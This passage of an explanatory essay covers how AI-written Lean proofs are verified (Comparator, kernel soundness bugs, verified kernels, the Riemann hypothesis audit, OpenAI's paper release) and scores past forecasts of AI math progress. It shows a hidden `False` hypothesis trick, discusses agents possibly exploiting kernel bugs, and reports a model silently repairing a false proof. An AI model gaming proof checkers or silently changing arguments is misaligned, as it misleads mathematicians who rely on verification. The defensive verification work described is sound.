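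He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and have no proof. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that let in too many groups, because that would make the theorem weaker and a proof could still exist.

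### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and could in theory delete everything on the disk.

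Even if the code compiles and contains a theorem with the right-looking statement, it may have proved something else. Suppose `FermatsLastTheorem` now has Mathlib's correct definition, and a file contains this:

```lean
variable (h : False)
include h

theorem fermat : FermatsLastTheorem := h.elim
```

The first two lines add the hypothesis `False` to every theorem below them. Lean has therefore proved only that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a falsehood, which is worthless because every statement does. In a large project, those lines could be far above the theorem, where a reader might miss them. `#print axioms` wouldn't expose the trick, because a hypothesis is not an axiom. In December 2025 Jason Rute warned of such inconsistent variables on the Lean community's chat server. He added that tricks by AI systems had been rare so far, and that Comparator, the tool meant to catch them, was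 still in beta at best.

Comparator works with two files, as its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, explains. The challenge file contains the statement with `sorry` for a proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat : FermatsLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

The solution file contains the full proof. The user lists the theorems to compare and the axioms to allow, normally the standard three. Comparator then checks that each listed theorem has the same statement in both files, that its proof uses only the allowed axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The trick above fails because the solution's `fermat` has an extra hypothesis. A person only has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the solution is. Lean FRO recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which it says includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

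### A bug in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the official kernel was missing a check, so it could accept a proof of a false statement. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

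Nanoda did not have this bug, but an older version of it accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated one. The disproof therefore passed both programs only because each had a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs shortly before, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the disproof.

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, was less impressed. Lean stores each proof as a large object so that other programs can recheck it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and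 that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This only partly weakens Paulson's argument, because Selsam was looking for bugs and nobody had relied on a false proof that used them.

The bigger worry was that an AI agent might find a kernel bug and use it to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. But AI has made bugs easier to find, and Lean's developers responded by tightening the kernel's checks and encouraging people to write more independent proof checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena tests these checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December it included 36 checkers.

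### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, thought the real fix was a checker proved never to accept a false statement. At the end of July he started on a more modest program that would justify each step of its checking in set theory as it ran. It worked on a sizable part of Mathlib but was too slow, because it had to carry an extra layer of set theory through every calculation. He then moved to a program that needs only one proof, made in advance, that covers everything it will ever check.

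The result was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that you can interpret every type as a set and every proof as showing something true about those sets. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm and flaws in the part of Lean's logic that it accepts. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

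Some risks remain:

- The proof assumes that set theory itself is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could in theory have let a faulty one through. To cause harm, the faulty proof would have to hide a real mistake in con-leche, and the theorem somebody wants to check would have to trigger that mistake.
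- The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust has its own compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same bug.

Since October 2026 Lean has included both checkers, along with nanoda and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. But the current method does not scale to the largest projects. De Moura mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion.

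### The Riemann proof, question by question

The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had one. In a slightly rearranged but equivalent form, it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition in brackets excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses `n + 1` instead of `n` because `ℕ` starts at 0, the same detail that caused the error in the Fermat example. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition.

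Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the other checks on the day of the announcement, with help from Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results. The middle column below gives the main thing each check guards against.

| Check | Guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every module | broken or missing files | no errors |
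| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | `sorry` and false axioms | only the standard three |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | a doctored definition of the zeta function | identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every module through the official kernel | code that avoided the kernel during compilation | all accepted |
| nanoda | bugs in the official kernel | accepted in 28 minutes |
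| lean4lean | bugs in the official kernel | all modules accepted |
| con-leche | bugs in any of these kernels, or in Lean's logic | accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche's comparison mode | a proof of some other statement | all five theorems match |

Two of these results took more than one attempt. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it used a kind of definition they didn't yet support. The newer version of con-leche did support it.

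Comparator was still running and the official kernel was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland last updated the page that evening. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that Comparator had confirmed the match and that the official kernel and con-ron had also accepted the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a 62-gigabyte file containing the proof as plain data. The checkers read only this file, so no program hidden in the original Lean code could have interfered with them.

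It would be hard to ask for a stronger check of the proof. An error would have to go undetected by several kernels written in different programming languages, two of which have correctness proofs of their own. Mathematicians have accepted many long proofs after much weaker checks by a few referees.

### OpenAI's October release

Most AI-written results do not get this much attention. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three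 hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Reports differ on how much of the release had Lean code:

- OpenAI wrote on October 6 that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more.
- Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.
- Buzzard wrote on November 12 that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also mentioned 290 theorems with Lean code.

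If both percentages refer to the 722 papers, they come to about 303 and 325 papers, an increase you'd expect if OpenAI was adding formalizations. The figure of 290 is lower because it counts theorems, and some theorems probably have more than one paper, since there are nearly twice as many papers as problems.

More importantly, Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

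For about one theorem in eight, Lean has not checked the result in the paper's title, although a reader who sees Lean code attached will naturally assume that it has. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. For the other theorems, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper. In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had done so.

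Some of the statements are easy to confirm. OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in the form that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Stating this takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, while the proof takes 199 pages on paper. Lean code also seems to have been a good indicator of a paper's quality in general. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

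A much smaller audit found the same weakness. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland asks Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Suppose the formal statement matches the paper and the Lean proof is valid. The theorem is then true, but the proof in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can happen with the theorem that

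```
p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1
```

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. (At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but *p*(0) is 1.) The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). It had silently repaired the argument. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check of the original proof would have concluded that a wrong proof was right.

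If an AI has to produce code that compiles, and a step in the paper is wrong or awkward to formalize, the quickest solution is often to prove something slightly different that still leads to the final theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One of them is in a lemma about a periodic function *F* of two variables. The lemma solves the equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and bounds the solution *φ* in terms of *F*:

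```
Paper:  (size of φ and its first m derivatives) ≤ C · (size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives)
Lean:   (size of φ and its first m derivatives) ≤ K · (size of F and its first m + 5 derivatives)
```

The numbers come from splitting *F* into waves, each with a pair of whole numbers *k* as its frequency. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* has height at most about |*k*|^−(*m* + 4). Solving for *φ* means dividing by a number that can be as small as about 1/|*k*|, so the height can grow to about |*k*|^−(*m* + 3). Taking *m* derivatives multiplies this by |*k*|^*m*, leaving |*k*|^−3. The sum of these heights over all frequencies is finite because, in two dimensions, any power below −2 is enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power −4, so it needs one more derivative of *F*.

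The paper's bound is stronger because it requires less of *F*, and the cited Lean code doesn't prove it. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, including the fifth extra derivative that the Lean proof requires. But a mathematician who wants to apply the lemma to a function with only four extra derivatives would have to check the paper's own proof.

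Their other main example is a bound on the flow of energy due to pressure. Both the bound and the argument for it differ between the paper and the Lean code. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity, so you can't recover the paper's bound from it.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. That seems right, because the Lean proof covers only the final theorem and the lemmas it contains, as they are stated in Lean.

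They also make a much broader claim, that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Translation is hard because prose can be ambiguous, so a translator first has to work out what the author meant. The claim rules out a translator that gets every possible text right, but we learn little from it about how often a good translator makes mistakes in ordinary papers. Similarly, programmers can usually tell whether their own programs will stop, even though no algorithm can do this for every program.

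### Correct but unexplained

Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, which a Lean check does not show. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says he believes theorems that Lean has checked but considers this "basically an appeal to authority." He does not feel that he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

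Friedman borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and the failed attempt will show them why they can't. On this view, mathematicians build intuition by doubting claims and testing them, so a certificate that removes the need for doubt also removes the exercise. Friedman describes an eminent mathematician who saw within one conversation which conditions a problem required, after Friedman and his advisor had needed months to see the same thing.

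More than two dozen Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An advisory group of mathematicians asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish its results but refused that request.

Other mathematicians put correctness first. Hales wants mathematics to be consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. An engineer or cryptographer who uses a theorem needs it to be true but doesn't need to know why it is. Mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a Lean proof is more reliable than most of the authorities they already trust.

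A Lean check can also make it more worthwhile to explain a proof. Until a few months ago, people would have dismissed a claim like Alpöge's as "crackpottery", in the words of Quanta Magazine, and few experts would have spent weeks on a note they couldn't follow. Because Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct, Rubinstein could start on his guide the next day without worrying that the proof would turn out to be wrong. Sernau and his colleagues could rewrite the code as drastically as they liked, since Lean would reject any mistakes. Their version, at 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, is still far from an explanation, but people are much more likely to find one in it.

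However, the Riemann hypothesis attracted many volunteers, and most of OpenAI's 722 papers will probably attract none. An author's name on a paper usually signals that somebody understands the proof, but OpenAI listed only itself. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand.

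## What did forecasters expect, and how did they do?

Hardly any recorded forecasts are about Lean itself. People mostly predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, how well it would score on benchmarks that ask for a final answer, or when it would solve a famous open problem. An AI can do all of this without writing any Lean. The closest thing to a long-range forecast about Lean is Kevin Buzzard's five-year, grant-funded plan to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

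### Gold at the olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and experts on the subjects of the questions. One question was when an AI would win gold at the olympiad. At the time, the best Lean prover solved 41% of miniF2F's school and contest problems.

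According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from three companies reached that score in July 2025.

The logarithmic score measures how far off such forecasts were. It takes the probability *p* that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower scores are better:

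```
score = −ln(p)

superforecasters:  −ln(0.023) = 3.77
domain experts:    −ln(0.086) = 2.45
a coin flip:       −ln(0.50)  = 0.69
```

Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to infinity, for one who was certain and wrong. The difference between two scores depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. The experts' probability for the gold medal was 3.7 times the superforecasters', so the scores in the first two lines differ by ln(3.7), or about 1.3.

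The coin-flip forecast of 50% scores best on this question, but it would do badly over many questions. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.02, the experts 0.09 and the coin flip 0.69. For events that happen less than about 5% of the time, a forecast of 2.3% scores better on average than one of 8.6%. Forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 8.6% can expect an average score of 0.29 by saying so, 0.35 by saying 2.3%, and 0.69 by saying 50%.

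Both superforecasters and experts clearly expected slower AI progress than occurred. One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability sometimes happen, but the tournament also included questions about scores on three AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems with short answers. Superforecasters gave 9.3% to the MATH result that occurred, and experts gave 21.4%. Across all four AI questions, the averages were 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. This is weaker evidence than four independent misses, because better language models raised all the scores together.

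Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public, though individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups overestimated at least one technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

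### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, had already estimated the probability that an AI would win an olympiad gold. Christiano's first estimate, in November 2021, was under 4%. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised it to 8%, because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and an AI would have four chances, from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said more than 16%.

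Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, worked out how much credit each of them should get, measured in bits:

```
gold by 2025:     log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
no gold by 2025:  log2(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 1/8 bit to Christiano
```

This is the logarithmic score in base 2. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. Christiano added that neither had thought about the question very carefully, so it would also be reasonable to update much less. In natural logarithms, where lower is better, Christiano scored 2.53 and Yudkowsky 1.83. Yudkowsky won, but the only probability he had committed to still implied that gold was unlikely.

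Christiano was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, and he was right. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving it in any of the four years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, with two exceptions. One was that problem 3 counts instead if it is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Without it, people would still be arguing about whether AlphaProof's solution counted, since it took days. In 2025 the gold-medal systems all failed on problem 6.

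A commenter with experience on an olympiad-level jury had told Christiano that his probabilities for AI winning gold and for AI solving the hardest problem were too close together. The commenter argued that gold should be much more likely, because a program could solve most geometry problems, and some in algebra and number theory, by brute calculation. In 2025, general-purpose models did reach gold without solving the hardest problem, but they did so by writing prose rather than by the brute calculation the commenter had in mind.

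The bet used the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, which required an AI to win gold with proofs written in Lean. One commenter doubted that OpenAI's result, which was in prose, met those conditions. But Harmonic's Aristotle had used Lean, so the forecast came true for both prose and Lean proofs.

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were much closer. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* opened in 2022 and used Christiano's post as its background. Soon after it opened, one of Christiano's commenters placed a bet that lowered the price of a gold by the end of 2025 from 58% to 40%. A later copy of the page shows a price of 82% in the first half of 2025, even though some traders objected that AI still couldn't do combinatorics. Even the 40% price scores 0.92, better than any of the named forecasters. But few people bother to correct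 a wrong price when doing so ties up their money for years, so this market's accuracy may have been partly luck.

At least one person bet money on the optimistic side. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager made with Michael Vassar after the release of GPT-4. The bet paid off before the deadline.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each problem has an answer, such as a number, that a program can check. A model doesn't have to write a proof, in prose or in Lean, so a correct forecast about FrontierMath is not a forecast about theorem provers.

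At the beginning of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the best score at the end of the year. The median answer was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people in AI who expected fast progress. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

The organizers gave respondents a useful starting point by updating the figures they showed them after OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% just before 2025. Anyone extrapolating from 2% would have had to predict a twentyfold rise to be right. Individual forecasts varied a lot around the median. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the rest, but they were no more accurate over the whole survey.

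On the other benchmarks, the same people missed in both directions:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected AI companies to train hard for it. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

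A forecast for 2030 did much worse. Only 23% of the experts on a large panel, described in the next part, predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of that year, but models had already reached 94% on it by September 2026.

A researcher at Epoch AI got closer by extending the trend. In an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, probably from the end of 2025, the researcher suggested that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of the following year.

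Litt replied that saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean that AI could do research. In his view, it mostly tests what a model knows. A person who lacks a fact has to discover it, which takes reasoning, while a model that has read the whole literature can recall it. Another Epoch researcher had some evidence for this. The benchmark's problems are rated for background knowledge, length of calculation and creativity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for the first two, but the creativity rating made no difference to its score. The Epoch AI researchers had seen the same pattern with GPT-5.

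### Millennium problems and journal papers

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. As of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, and the Riemann hypothesis was among the other six.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and government. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040, as worded in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

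Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The superforecaster in the interview said the question hadn't felt harder than the others, but that only the result would show how hard it was.

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Claude's part was at least substantial assistance by any reasonable reading, so the panel's 10% forecast for 2027 scores 2.30. The panel did better than the superforecasters did on the olympiad, but it still considered this outcome unlikely.

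Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) set a stricter test, requiring an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who answered gave a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge guided Claude and published only Lean code with a four-page note, so his proof meets neither condition. Two Manifold markets with nearly the same question and title had very different prices for 2025 to 2029, with 31% in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 55% in the other. Each had only about 50 traders, so neither price is strong evidence.

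Litt, who teaches at the University of Toronto, made several forecasts that are specific enough to check. In July 2025, just after the olympiad results, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Such a proof came 16 months later. Litt had added that the obstacles he listed, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, might soon disappear.

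In the Epoch AI interview, he gave about a 15% chance that anyone, human or machine, would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. He predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously in that time. He also assumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new objects and theories, whereas Alpöge and Claude mostly combined existing tools. The Riemann proof doesn't contradict his prediction about autonomous solutions, because an expert steered that work for weeks.

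In March 2025, Litt also bet Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be writing papers as good as the year's best by 2030. He gave odds of 3 to 1, which imply a 25% chance that it would. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The papers must be in number theory and match the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge.

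In the interview, Litt said he would now go a little higher than 25%. By February 2026 he had moved much further, writing, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He wrote this months before the unit distance counterexample, one of the big results of 2026.

Much older forecasts from AI researchers gave later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which the research group AI Impacts helped conduct. The median estimate was that AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition in 34 years, or about 2050. AxiomProver did it in December 2025. The median was 43 years for AI that routinely proves theorems worthy of top journals and also comes up with the statements. AI now does the proving, but it's less clear that it chooses good theorems to prove,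 so the 43-year forecast is still unresolved.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the AI Digest survey, published ten predictions in January 2026. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. In August she checked the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

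The easier task in mathematics was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July. The harder task was to write, from scratch, a paper that could appear in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that formal checkers accepted. People objected that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write a good paper. Cotra called the outcome ambiguous but felt that AI had met the prediction in spirit, because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

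Progress in other areas was slower. AI had finished a Pokémon game and probably made a passable visual novel, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had given an 80% chance that AI would plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, but she couldn't find a documented case.

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of December (four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones). By mid-August about four had, counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, so her forecasts as a set don't look far off. She thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, and was well ahead in mathematics. Several people whose judgment she respects had earlier told her the predictions were probably too bullish.

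### Buzzard's five-year plan

A research plan also contains forecasts, because it commits people and money to work that the planner doesn't expect anyone else to finish first. Buzzard, posting as xenaproject (2023), announced his grant in October 2023. The grant began a year later, and its funding ends in September 2029, according to Imperial College London's project page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

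Buzzard was confident of achieving one main objective, which was to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s. The Lean proof would assume those older results and formalize what came after, most importantly a theorem known as R = T. R is an algebraic object built from Galois representations, and T is one built from modular forms. Showing that they match is the core of Wiles's argument. Buzzard warned that it would take a long time just to define R, T and the map between them. He didn't know whether the whole proof could be formalized in five years.

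He also named three pieces of older mathematics that he couldn't see a way to avoid, though he planned to leave their proofs until later. Two of these were Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves and global class field theory. Class field theory uses only arithmetic inside a number system to describe the extensions of that system whose symmetries can be applied in any order without changing the result. The global theory deals with systems such as the rational numbers, and is harder than the local version, which deals with one prime at a time.

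In July 2025 Buzzard and Richard Hill taught a week-long workshop in Oxford on formalizing class field theory. According to the Lean community's *Formalizing Class Field Theory*, participants worked on the local version to prepare for a longer project. A year later they had nearly finished it. Buzzard wrote on his blog that in 2025 the global version "seemed like a fantasy."

On June 26, 2026, 11 months after the workshop, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced the complete Lean proof of the unit distance counterexample. He had steered the company's Sol model to write it. Earlier versions had assumed one theorem, whose proof requires large parts of global class field theory and takes more than 100 pages on paper. Buzzard ran the code and found that it proved hard theorems in class field theory. He wrote on the Xena Project blog that this was perhaps when he realized that huge AI-written developments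 of mathematics were inevitable.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September, less than two years into the five-year grant. It doesn't assume any earlier results without proof, including those from the 1980s. The agents' own argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. That was enough because people had already formalized the theorem for a class of exponents that includes the smaller primes.

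Buzzard's grant was £1 million. The Next Web estimates from the public price of a similar Claude model that the successful run's output would have cost about $300,000, though Anthropic's actual costs are unknown.

The plan may well have been accurate as a forecast of what people could do, but it left out the possibility that AI would do the work first. Parts of the plan still apply. Buzzard also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive guide to the modern proof, and Anthropic's code does neither, as Xena points out. Mathlib's reviewers are reluctant even to look at AI-written code, and they already had some 3,000 proposed changes open.

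Buzzard introduced Taylor's account of mathematicians who formalize their own papers with AI by writing that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024. His errors are easy to find partly because he has been unusually open about being surprised.

Litt, by contrast, correctly expected the AI tools for formalization to improve dramatically within a few years. In the Epoch AI interview, he gave this as one reason he wasn't working on formalization. He also imagined a strange, uncommented Lean proof of a hard theorem, from which it would be difficult to extract a human argument. The proof Alpöge released within about a year fits that description well.

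### The forecasts side by side

The table gives logarithmic scores for probability forecasts and plain differences for the others. "Either" means a proof in prose or in Lean would count.

| Who and when | Question | Form of the mathematics | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | When will AI match the best Putnam entrants? | either | about 2050 | all 12 problems solved within days, December 2025 | about 25 years too late |
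| Christiano, February 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2022–2025? | Lean, under the original rules | under 8% | yes, July 2025 | at least 2.53 |
| Yudkowsky, February 2022 | Ability to win olympiad gold by end of 2025? | Lean, under the original rules | over 16% | yes | at most 1.83 |
| Christiano, February 2022 | Hardest olympiad problem solved in 2022–2025? | Lean, under the original rules | 4% | no, under his rule | 0.04 |
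| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025? | either | 2.3% | yes | 3.77 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025? | either | 8.6% | yes | 2.45 |
| Buzzard, October 2023 | Fermat reduced to 1980s results by September 2029? | Lean | confident | full proof by AI, September 2026 | three years too late |
| Manifold traders, early 2025 | Olympiad gold by end of 2025? | either | 82% | yes | 0.20 |
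| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Best FrontierMath score at end of 2025? | final answers | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| Litt, March 2025 | *Annals*-level papers by AI alone by 2030? | prose | 25% | open | he expects to lose |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027? | either | 10% | yes, November 2026 | 2.30 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | The same by 2040? | either | 60% | yes | 0.51 |
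| Litt, about the end of 2025 | Riemann hypothesis proved within ten years? | either | 15% | yes, November 2026 | 1.90 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad? | either | 80% | yes, July 2026 | 0.22 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Paper fit for a top journal or conference in 2026? | prose | 20% | ambiguous | 1.61 if yes |

### Which forecasts end up in such a table

Most of the large errors are forecasts that were too slow, but the table exaggerates this pattern because you can score a long-range forecast in 2026 only if the event has already happened. The table can therefore include forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s that were too slow, but none that will turn out to have been too fast. If the Riemann hypothesis were still open, for example, nobody could score the panel's forecast for 2040 for another 14 years, or Litt's 15% for another nine.

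People also remember forecasts selectively, which adds to the bias. They quote Litt's "Obviously not" because a proof followed so soon. A bet between two well-known people also gets more attention than hundreds of survey answers. In earlier decades, the errors people remembered were forecasts that had been too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, and critics cited the prediction for decades as an example of hype.

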